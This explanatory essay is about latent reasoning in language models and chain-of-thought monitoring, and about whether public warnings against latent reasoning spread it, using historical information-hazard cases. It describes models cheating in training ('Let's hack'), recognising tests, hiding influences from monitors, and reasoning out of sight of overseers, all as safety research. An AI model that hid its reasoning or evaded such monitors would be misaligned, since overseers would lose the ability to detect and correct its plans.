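# Publicly warning against latent reasoning in AI: the risk of advertising it and the cost to credibility

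## What is latent reasoning, and why do safety researchers warn against it?

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a language model carries out in its internal numerical states, without putting the steps into words. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) define it in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* as reasoning in "opaque continuous vectors as opposed to natural language tokens". By contrast, today's leading models do much of their harder reasoning in a chain of thought, which is intermediate text they write before answering. People and monitoring software can read this text.

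Some machine-learning researchers would like models to reason in their internal numbers instead of in text, because text is slow and carries less information. Many AI safety researchers would like developers to keep the reasoning in text, because reading the chain of thought is one of the few ways to notice what a model is doing before it acts. They have said so publicly in papers, forecasts and blog posts, often informally calling latent reasoning "neuralese", though people still disagree about which designs the name covers.

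Developers who hear a public warning against latent reasoning learn that the method exists and might work, which could draw them towards it. And if other machine-learning researchers find the warning overblown, they may pay less attention to the next one. How much either risk matters depends partly on what latent reasoning is and how good the case against it is.

### One reasoning step in a transformer

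Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer. Suppose a user asks one when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:50 and takes 85 minutes. So far, the model has written "85 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes. 14:50 plus 1 hour is".

The model works with numbers rather than words, as Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* (2025) explains. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a string of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on them and mixes in information from the surrounding tokens. The top layer's numbers for the last token form a hidden state, so called because nobody outside the model sees it. The model uses that hidden state to work out which token probably comes next, here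 "15". It adds the token to the text and runs the longer text through the layers again. After a few more passes the text reads "15:50", and the model can add the remaining 25 minutes.

Writing "15:50" down makes that result available to the model's bottom layers on the next pass. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it allows only a fixed number of operations in a row. A mechanism called attention lets later passes use numbers computed for earlier tokens, but each layer can only draw on results from lower layers. The bottom layers therefore can't use a result that first appears near the top unless the model writes it as a token, because only the token passes from the top back to the bottom.

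A token can carry far less information than a model's hidden state, so an engineer could easily see it as a bottleneck. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form from April 2025, calculates that choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, roughly the size of a single number in the model's own format. A hidden state holds thousands of such numbers. The research model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, or exactly 16 bits per token, and a hidden state of 5,280 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers hold 84,480 bits, over five thousand times as much as a token. These are raw capacities, and a model may use only a fraction of its hidden state's capacity.

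### Two ways to keep the reasoning in numbers

The most direct way around the bottleneck is to skip the token. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), with a system they called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". In language mode, Coconut generates text like any other language model. A special marker switches it to latent mode, in which it feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token embedding. After some number of these steps, another marker returns it to language mode.

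Hao and colleagues trained the system in stages. They began with examples of written reasoning, then replaced the first written step with latent ones, then the first two, continuing in this way. At each stage they scored the model only on the remaining text, so a hidden state had to help predict that text but didn't have to match the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model may find better representations than human language offers. They also report that one hidden state can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas written reasoning must follow one of them. Both features make the model harder to oversee.

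The other design still produces tokens but does more computation before each one. In a recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, the numbers for a token go through the same layers several times before the model produces the next token. The model that Geiping and colleagues built has two layers that take in the text, four that form a loop, and two that turn the result back into a prediction. With 32 passes through the loop, the numbers go through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats. The researchers varied the number of passes at random during training so that users could later choose more for harder problems.

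Much of the appeal is economic. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes a small open model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs 22 layers twice. As Raschka points out, this costs about as much computation as a 44-layer model but needs only half the memory for those layers' weights. Geiping and colleagues add that looping needs no specially written examples of reasoning, and they hope it will capture kinds of thought that resist words, such as spatial thinking. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model that uses recurrent depth, according to press reports that Hashim (2026) discusses in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

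People often confuse the two designs, but the difference matters a good deal for oversight. A looped model still has to reduce its results to a token after every few loops. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) distinguish recurrence in depth from recurrence across steps. They show that looping in depth only delays the point at which a model that must keep updating its picture of a changing situation runs out of layers. They work at Google DeepMind, regard this limit as a defect, and want models to shift from explicit thought traces to internal dynamics. Coconut has no such limit while it stays in latent mode.

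Some newer designs combine written and latent reasoning. The model in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) writes a token at every step and also feeds its hidden state back. A reader sees what looks like an ordinary chain of thought, but not the hidden state, which can carry much more information than the text.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure of how far a given design goes in this direction. It treats everything between the prompt and the answer as one large circuit of simple operations, in which people can read some points, such as the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not cross a readable point. Since the same function can have many circuits, the measure uses the shallowest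 one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table would make any model seem shallow.

Serial depth is the number of operations that can each depend on the one before, which is roughly what planning and long deduction require. A transformer also does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel, but that doesn't add to its serial depth.

For most purposes it is enough to count layers. A model with 32 layers has 32 layers of unreadable work between one token and the next. Loop the whole stack twice and it has 64, the same as a 64-layer model that runs once. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, gives a finer formula for standard transformers:

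depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here h is the number of values in the hidden state, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean "round up". With h = 4,096 and n = 131,072, each layer adds 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 operations. The 32-layer model has a depth of 2,624, and two loops double it to 5,248.

Now give the same model 100 steps of thinking:

| Design (32 layers, 100 thinking steps) | What returns to the bottom of the stack | Opaque depth in layers | Opaque depth in operations |
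|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | One token | 32 | 2,624 |
| Stack looped twice, written chain of thought | One token | 64 | 5,248 |
| Coconut-style latent steps | Hidden state | 3,200 | 262,400 |

The first and last rows involve about the same amount of serial work, but in the first, a readable token interrupts it every 32 layers. By Redwood's count in September 2026, no open-source model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000 operations. A hundred latent steps would give this fairly modest model fifteen times that depth, while the looped version would need seven loops to exceed it. So looping is a matter of degree. Redwood notes that two passes through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120, but also that even doubling the depth equals years of growth at the usual pace.

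The measure depends heavily on which points count as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of Redwood's formula, defines readability by the text's origin. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, nobody has since added new symbols without human meanings, and nobody has converted the tokens into a code for something else. A company can therefore calculate the figure before it trains anything, but a chain of thought can count as readable even when later training has turned it into gibberish. Depth is an upper limit on how much reasoning a model could do out of sight, and it does not show what the model actually does there.

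### The case for keeping the chain of thought readable

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give the fullest joint statement of the safety argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July. They start from the bottleneck that Coconut's designers wanted to remove. They argue that for a hard enough task, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, because it has nowhere else to hold long runs of serial reasoning. People can by default understand this text, because the model learned language from human writing. If the gravest misbehaviour, such as sabotage or an escape from the company's servers, takes long planning, some of that planning should show up in the chain of thought.

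They distinguish this necessity from a weaker habit. On easier tasks, a model may think out loud without needing to, which is useful, but it could stop doing so. The necessity is harder for a model to escape, but latent reasoning would remove it.

In practice, a second AI system reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, and the developer can then block the action or have someone review it. Korbak and colleagues report that this already works to a useful extent. Models that cheat in training or follow malicious instructions on a website often write this in their reasoning; one example is "Let's hack". Researchers have also been able to see from the text when a model recognises that it is being tested, which makes the test result less trustworthy.

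Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because several ordinary development choices could end it. Heavier training on correct answers alone might let the text drift away from legible English. Developers might also train the text itself to be short or inoffensive, which would teach the model to tidy up its reasoning for the reader. Even training that targets only the final answer can affect the reasoning, since the same weights produce both. These choices all damage an existing chain of thought, but a change of architecture might leave a model with no need to verbalise its reasoning at all. They cite Coconut and the recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues as examples.

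The requests are mild compared with the alarmed tone of some later warnings. Korbak and colleagues ask frontier developers to build good tests of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing or intends from its chain of thought. They also ask developers to publish the results in the safety documents that accompany a new model, and to weigh them when deciding what to train and release. They suggest that developers "might consider" whether to go ahead with an architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and that they record the decision if they release the model. They do not ask for a ban, and they caution against firm promises to preserve the chain of thought in its present form, because such promises could rule out better safety methods.

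Much of the paper's weight came from who wrote and endorsed it. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Others came from Meta, Amazon, Scale AI, Magic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and independent safety groups. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Samuel Bowman endorsed it. The paper says that its views are not necessarily those of the contributors' employers, so it shows that senior people at the companies took the worry seriously in 2025 but doesn't commit any company to anything.

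### The written record is incomplete

Critics of the argument reply that the chain of thought was never a full account of what a model computes, so losing it matters less than the warnings imply. The evidence for the premise is solid. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered models' written reasoning, such as by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the final answer changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

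Those models came before today's reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, planted cues in exam questions and found that when a cue sways a model's answer, reasoning models mention it much more reliably than older models do. The tasks were artificial and tested only this aspect of honesty. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found the newer models more faithful, though still not entirely so.

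Ordinary models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything. Engels and colleagues point to recent models that combine several facts in a single forward pass, with no change in architecture. If that continues, models will need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks, whether or not anyone builds another model like Coconut.

Korbak and colleagues concede nearly all of this. They call reasoning traces "incomplete representations" and warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought does not show that a model is harmless. They defend the narrower claim that monitoring an incomplete record still catches some problems. The text only has to reveal what the monitor is looking for, not every cause of a decision. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) draws the same distinction between monitorability and faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in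 which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. The critics' reply therefore refutes the view that a clean chain of thought proves safety, but it is a much weaker objection to the argument that developers should not give up a partly working safeguard before they have another.

Hidden states can be read to some extent. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* describes an experiment on a Coconut-style model with a planted flaw, in which a probe (a small classifier that reads the internal numbers) detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew what they had planted, whereas an overseer reading text can come across a plan that nobody thought to look for.

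Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) have now tested looped models directly, with mixed results. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, they gave small open models questions along with the correct answer, presented as the user's guess, and told the models to hide what had influenced them. A monitor then read the chain of thought for signs that the model had used the guess. When the researchers raised the number of loops in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, but scores barely changed on five of the eight kinds of task. Looped models as a group were no harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although differences in training data also affect those comparisons. The Ouro models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, far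 fewer than frontier models, and normally run with four loops, so neither the drops in score nor the findings of little difference are strong evidence.

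## How could a warning promote the thing it warns against?

Meta's researchers had already published Coconut when Korbak and colleagues named it as a threat to monitorability, so the warning did not reveal anything secret. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why repeating public information can still do harm.

### Drawing attention to what people already know

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, can also be enough, because a capable listener can work out the rest. In an attention hazard, "the mere drawing of attention" to a potent idea raises the risk, even if the idea is already in the open literature and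 the listener learns nothing new.

Bostrom reasons that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from and doesn't know which are any good. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, that person has a fair idea of where to look. He adds that the "buzz" around an idea is one sign of its potential, so further discussion can add to the risk long after the idea became public.

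A warning can draw attention to an idea even among people who already know about it, because people know of far more ideas than they have time to pursue. Researchers at an AI company may well have read the Coconut paper and set it aside along with many others, and a warning could lead them to give it higher priority. This attention hazard differs from a leak, which does harm only by reaching people who didn't know the secret. Showing that an idea was already widely known therefore doesn't show that warning about it was harmless.

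Developers are not much like Bostrom's adversary, though. An expert's statement that a weapon would kill many people makes the weapon more attractive to a terrorist. Developers want a better model and would usually prefer a safe one, so a warning gives them both a reason to use the method (it may work) and a reason to avoid it. The theory of attention hazards covers only the first reason, so it shows that warning about a published method can do harm, but not that the harm outweighs the good. Bostrom says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it didn't exist.

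Silence can also be risky. Bostrom points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it seem valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by his account, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If safety researchers agreed never to mention latent reasoning and the agreement leaked, the leak would advertise the technique.

### Five ways to speed adoption

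This worry came up in September 2026, when critics attacked OpenAI over the reported design of Astra. In *What is neuralese?*, the blogger Linch (2026) paraphrases one reply from OpenAI's side as asking whether the critics weren't afraid of "manifesting the thing that you hate". That phrase could describe at least five ways a warning might promote what it warns against, and they affect different people.

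In the simplest case, a developer might learn of the method from the warning. That would require someone who has the staff and computers to build such a model but has never heard of it, and frontier developers can't employ many such people. Linch makes a similar point in reply to OpenAI, arguing that people at the leading companies know much more about neuralese than the public does, in some cases because they are building it. The warning is more likely to attract start-ups, academic groups and students looking for a research subject, and perhaps a few senior managers who don't read papers on model architecture.

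A developer who knows the method may still doubt that it works. Coconut and the looped model by Geiping and colleagues were research projects, and results in small models don't always carry over to large ones. To such a developer, an expert's fear is some evidence that the method works, since nobody needs to fear a method that fails. Some warnings also argue for the method directly. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the method's appeal. The writer complains about the computing wasted on words like "the" and "is", and asks, "Why not use a continuous latent space for reasoning?" Linch, by contrast, writes that the theoretical benefits "have not really been demonstrated or realized", which gives a doubter much less encouragement.

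A critic's alarm can convince a developer that latent reasoning is powerful only if the developer respects the critic's technical judgement and has no better evidence. A company that has run its own experiments has better evidence, and a developer who thinks safety researchers don't understand machine learning will infer nothing about the method from their fear of it. So a warning is unlikely to both damage its author's credibility with a listener and convince that listener that latent reasoning is powerful.

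The name "neuralese" could also promote latent reasoning. Researchers had been working on continuous thought, recurrent depth and looped transformers, and an outsider had to know the field to see these as one subject. "Neuralese" gives them one memorable name. Two days after the first press report on Astra's design, Hashim wrote that "everyone's suddenly very worried" about it. A catchy name matters most to people who direct money and effort without reading the papers, such as executives, investors and researchers in neighbouring fields, and only if they don't already have a handy word. Specialists already have "latent reasoning". The name also helps opponents, because an employee who wants to object in a meeting or a legislator who wants to draft a rule needs a word for the technique. And because people meet the word mostly in complaints, it may do little to make the technique attractive.

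Many warnings are also forecasts, and a forecast that everyone will adopt a method can help to bring that about. Linch calls Astra's reported design "an obvious intermediate step on the path to full neuralese" and sees no reason for companies to stop there, short of tough regulation or a revolt by employees. A developer that had been holding out, or an engineer there who had been arguing against the change, might conclude that resistance is pointless. The forecast can only discourage people who have some power to refuse, want to do so, and have until now believed it could work. Linch softens the effect by naming what might prevent the outcome.

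Fear of rivals is the most worrying of the five, because it works on well-informed people at the largest companies. A frontier developer may have tested latent reasoning and rejected it on safety grounds, yet reverse that decision on hearing that a competitor uses it. For that to happen, the developer must be in a close race, be unable to see what the competitor is really doing, and suspect that the competitor gains by it. A company can act on a false rumour too, although Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to have had this risk in mind. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that Pachocki rushed to head off misunderstandings about Astra that might lead to a race to the bottom on monitorability.

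### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether a warning does more harm than good depends on how many developers are in each of these positions and how much the warning influences them. The numbers below are invented, and are only meant to show which quantities matter.

Suppose five frontier developers know of latent reasoning. A public warning makes each of them 5 percentage points less likely to adopt it, perhaps because their own staff object. That prevents 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 adoptions on average. Another twenty developers have never heard of the method, and the warning makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to adopt it, which causes 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 adoptions on average. The warning helps on balance, but it reduces the expected number of adoptions by only 0.05.

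Suppose the alarm also makes each of the five frontier developers 2 percentage points more likely to adopt the method for fear of rivals. That causes another 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 adoptions, so the warning now does net harm by the same small margin. It would break even if fear of rivals made each frontier developer just 1 percentage point more likely to adopt the method, a change too small to detect.

Counting adoptions gives a start-up the same weight as OpenAI. If the greatest danger comes from the most capable models, it makes more sense to weight each developer by its computing power. Say each of the five has 16% of the total and each of the twenty has 1%.

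| Effect of the warning (all numbers invented) | Change in expected adoptions | Change in expected share of computing power used for latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers heed the warning | −0.25 | −4.0 points |
| Smaller developers learn of the method | +0.20 | +0.2 points |
| **Net, without fear of rivals** | **−0.05** | **−3.8 points** |
| Frontier developers fear their rivals | +0.10 | +1.6 points |
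| **Net, with fear of rivals** | **+0.05** | **−2.2 points** |

With this weighting, the warning helps in both cases. The twenty small developers barely affect the result, however many of them learn about latent reasoning from the warning. To cancel the benefit, fear of rivals would have to make each frontier developer 4.75 percentage points more likely to adopt the method, nearly as much as the warning deters them. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the warning's net effect on the five frontier developers, which already knew about latent reasoning.

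This probably understates the small developers' influence, because a start-up or a university group can show that a method works and a large company can then copy it. Suppose each adoption among the twenty small developers raises the chance of adoption by 10 percentage points at each of the five large ones. The 0.20 adoptions that the warning causes among small developers would then lead to another 0.20 × 5 × 0.10 = 0.10 among the large ones. That adds 1.6 points of computing power, as much as fear of rivals does. With both effects included, the warning still helps, but only by 0.6 points, and slightly more pessimistic guesses would mean it does net harm.

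The calculation also depends on developers hearing about latent reasoning only from the warning, when they also hear about it from papers, conferences and competitors. In *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a forum discussion about AI warnings in general, a commenter suggests that commercial hype and much larger incentives now far outweigh any push from safety researchers. The same commenter finds something "uncritical" in that line of reasoning, and anyone whose own contribution is small could use it as an excuse. But if it is right, the twenty uninformed developers will soon find out anyway, and most of the 0.20 adoptions that the example attributes to the warning would happen without it.

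### When any one researcher can decide for everyone

A researcher might make a calculation like this, decide that a warning would do more harm than good, and say nothing. That achieves little if a colleague reaches a different answer and publishes a warning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if every member means well.

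In their model, N people can each take some action, here publishing a warning. The action has a true value V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each person makes an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the errors are independent and F is their cumulative distribution, the chance that at least one person acts when the true value is negative is

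P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the true value of publishing is V* = −1, and researchers' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single researcher wrongly publishes 16% of the time. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% with four researchers, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. Each estimate is unbiased, but the most optimistic researcher decides for everyone, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. The winner of an auction tends to overpay for the same reason.

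Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": in such a situation, people should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They can pool their reasoning beforehand, or each can estimate what the action is probably worth *given that* everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a person in a group of four should act only if their estimate is above 1, whereas someone alone could act on any estimate above zero. If neither approach is possible, people can follow how they think a majority would vote, even if they privately disagree. Pooling is a problem when the information itself is the hazard, because consulting people spreads it. That hardly matters for latent reasoning, because the methods are in published papers.

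The unilateralist's curse fits a first disclosure better than it fits warnings about a method that is already public. In the basic model, the outcome depends only on whether at least one person acts. But each public warning adds attention, so a tenth researcher who keeps quiet still makes some difference. Safety researchers also read one another's work, so their errors are surely not independent. Twenty of them may behave more like three or four independent researchers, which weakens the curse but makes the whole group more likely to be wrong together.

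The opposite problem arises when everyone must agree before the group acts. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group acts too seldom. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. A joint warning that needs every signatory's approval could also be blocked by one refusal, and the public would never hear about it.

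The curse also applies to developers. Any of them can adopt latent reasoning without the others' consent, so the one most confident of its safety is likely to go first, and commercial pressure makes this worse. Safety researchers can't prevent that by staying silent. A shared rule might prevent it, but companies, governments and outside researchers can't easily agree on one if nobody discusses the subject openly.

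Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowers are an awkward case for the principle of conformity. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US study of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against it, but Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. Part of their answer is that the imagined vote could include people who aren't in a position to act. This matters for latent reasoning because AI company staff might well vote for silence, while the people who will have to live with the models might not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more strongly, and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from doing something.

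Bostrom's earlier paper similarly cautions that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on privacy. Linch finds OpenAI's replies to its critics "suspiciously convenient" for the company. An interested party can still be right about attention hazards, but it ought to say which developers would change their behaviour, and why.

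### What the attention is for

Korbak and colleagues wanted their position paper to draw attention to the readable chain of thought. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, a senior author, told TechCrunch that it could disappear within a few years if people didn't concentrate on it. He described publishing the paper as "a mechanism to get more research and attention on this topic" before that happened (Al-Sibai, *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand*).

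Some of that research now exists. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) appeared three months later and proposes tests of whether a reader can follow the chain of thought and how much of the relevant reasoning it covers. Anyone with a capable language model can run them cheaply with a prompt from the paper. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that developers can train a model to be easier to monitor, whether or not its monitorability has degraded, though nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts at evasion. Such training would be of little use against full latent reasoning, because a monitor gains nothing from a chain of thought that carries no information beyond the prompt.

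Both papers build on the position paper, which is the kind of response Baker hoped for, though their authors might have done similar work without it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also lists latent reasoning among the threats in its introduction and cites Coconut. Researchers who work to preserve monitorability thus also publicize latent reasoning, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it.

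Korbak and colleagues even asked for research on the designs they were worried about, including how much unusual architectures damage monitorability and whether hybrids could keep some of the reasoning visible while doing the rest in latent form. That research might lead to a safer design, but it might also make latent reasoning practical for a company that had given up on it.

The same researchers considered recommending that companies show the chain of thought to users, who could then report problems. But they thought the attention might backfire, because embarrassing passages would put companies under pressure to train the text to look safe. They made no recommendation either way.

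*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* makes a broader argument for speaking up. Written at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities, it argues that publishing information about what models can do significantly improves society's ability to handle the risks, though its author admits that this is controversial. Linch makes a similar argument about neuralese. The frontier developers already know about it, but journalists, legislators and most of the public don't, and they can't call for regulation of something they have never heard of. Silence would mainly keep the subject from the people most likely to restrain the developers. The value of informing them depends on whether they can act in time. If frontier developers will adopt latent reasoning sooner or later, a warning that delays them by a year is useful mainly if someone uses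 that year to improve monitoring or establish an effective rule.

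## What do earlier warnings and silences show?

People have warned about dangerous technologies before, and they have sometimes agreed to keep quiet about them. In a few cases, letters and interviews record how the other side reacted. These cases can show that a warning sometimes attracts the wrong people and how that happens, but not how often, because warnings that attracted nobody leave no record of their effect. Many warnings that worked leave no such record either, since a company that quietly drops a risky method has little reason to announce it.

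### Al-Qaeda's letter of 1999

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that they were easy to make. The Wall Street Journal recovered the letter from an al-Qaeda computer after the fall of the Taliban. The website 911plus reproduces the passage from Peter Bergen's book *The Osama bin Laden I Know*.

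*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) goes further, saying that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. It makes this claim in one sentence and relies on another writer for it. The letter itself supports only the weaker claim that one leader traced his interest to his enemies' fears. Nobody knows what the group would have done if those enemies had kept quiet. Zawahiri had also trained as a surgeon, so he almost certainly knew already that germs kill people. More likely, the warnings led him to give much higher priority to an idea he already had, which would make this an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

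The concern he heard from his enemies was that the weapons were within reach as well as terrible. The claim that they were within reach would help persuade a doubter that the method works.

The resemblance to latent reasoning is slight. Al-Qaeda, unlike AI developers, was the kind of adversary Bostrom had in mind. It also had little expertise of its own and relied on its enemies' judgement. Lewis and colleagues think an adversary's expertise matters a good deal. They argue that sharing easily discovered facts is usually fine when the worry is a few sophisticated actors, who know them already or soon will, but can be risky when the worry is a large number of unsophisticated actors, many of whom would never have discovered them on their own. Frontier developers are plainly among the sophisticated few.

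Even a state with scientific expertise can be influenced by what its rivals say publicly. Lewis and colleagues also report, again in a single sentence, that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons at Geneva, Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons useful and began developing its own. Japan had laboratories and trained scientists, but they could not have learned from biology what the country's rivals valued. The same fear of rivals could also move an AI company, and one outside a joint pledge against latent reasoning might read the pledge as a sign that the signatories rate the method highly.

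### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

From 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and that somebody would use it to build a bomb. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also found scientific secrecy alien, and some suspected him of wanting money because he had patented his ideas to control them.

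Szilard tried again in January 1939, in New York, when news arrived that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

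On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembers telling Joliot that nothing should be published if splitting uranium released neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. In the letter Weart describes, he was much more tentative. He wrote that perhaps steps should be taken, and that he would send a cable if anybody agreed on some. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot, mentioning that he was also studying fission but saying nothing about secrecy. When no cable came, the French concluded that the idea had been dropped, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

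The campaign became organised only then. Szilard and his friends persuaded the Columbia group to hold back its papers, brought in a reluctant Niels Bohr, and won the support of prominent British physicists. They also proposed a sensible way to protect credit, in which scientists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, and the journals would delay printing them. Joliot's group replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported related work in Washington.

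Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, attributes Joliot's refusal to one published letter. Weart gives more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group feared that others would overtake it and that it would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. The same request from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.

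In April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so their paper made a chain reaction look easier than it is. The paper convinced many physicists. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, German scientists wrote to two ministries in Berlin, and official research began in both countries.

The technical result started this, but it reached governments in the form of warnings. Szilard did the same in America later in 1939, when he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the danger of a German bomb. The government set up a committee to support fission research, though it did very little at first. Szilard had worked hardest to keep fission secret, yet he helped to start the American programme by pointing to a rival. Fear of rivals has the best support in this history of all the ways a warning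 can speed adoption.

### What successful secrecy required

Secrecy did eventually work, in a narrow way. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior physicist who had earlier judged secrecy hopeless, then asked Fermi to hold the result back. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong, gave up on carbon and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

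That summer another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject. The government had no part in it. Physicists now accepted such control because of the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed any such scheme six months earlier, but France was now collapsing.

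None of these conditions holds for latent reasoning. Fermi and Anderson had a number that was hard to measure and that nobody else had. The designs of Coconut and several looped models were published by researchers who want people to use them. More importantly, Szilard was asking the people with the results to withhold them, whereas safety researchers who stop criticising latent reasoning remove nothing from the literature. Someone who discovered how to make it work reliably in a frontier model would be in Fermi's position and might have good reason to stay quiet, but someone who objects to a method that Meta has published is not in that position.

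### Flyorov notices the missing papers

Papers on atomic subjects disappeared from scientific journals from the end of 1940, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split on its own, was serving in the air force and still trying to follow the research from the front. When he found that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear physics, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to say that the Soviet Union needed one too.

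How much Flyorov's letters affected events is uncertain. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* reports that Sergei Kaftanov, who was in charge of science for the wartime government, remembered them as one of the essential reasons for the Soviet decision. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, in a 1995 review for The New York Review of Books, was less sure that the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself, because Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible.

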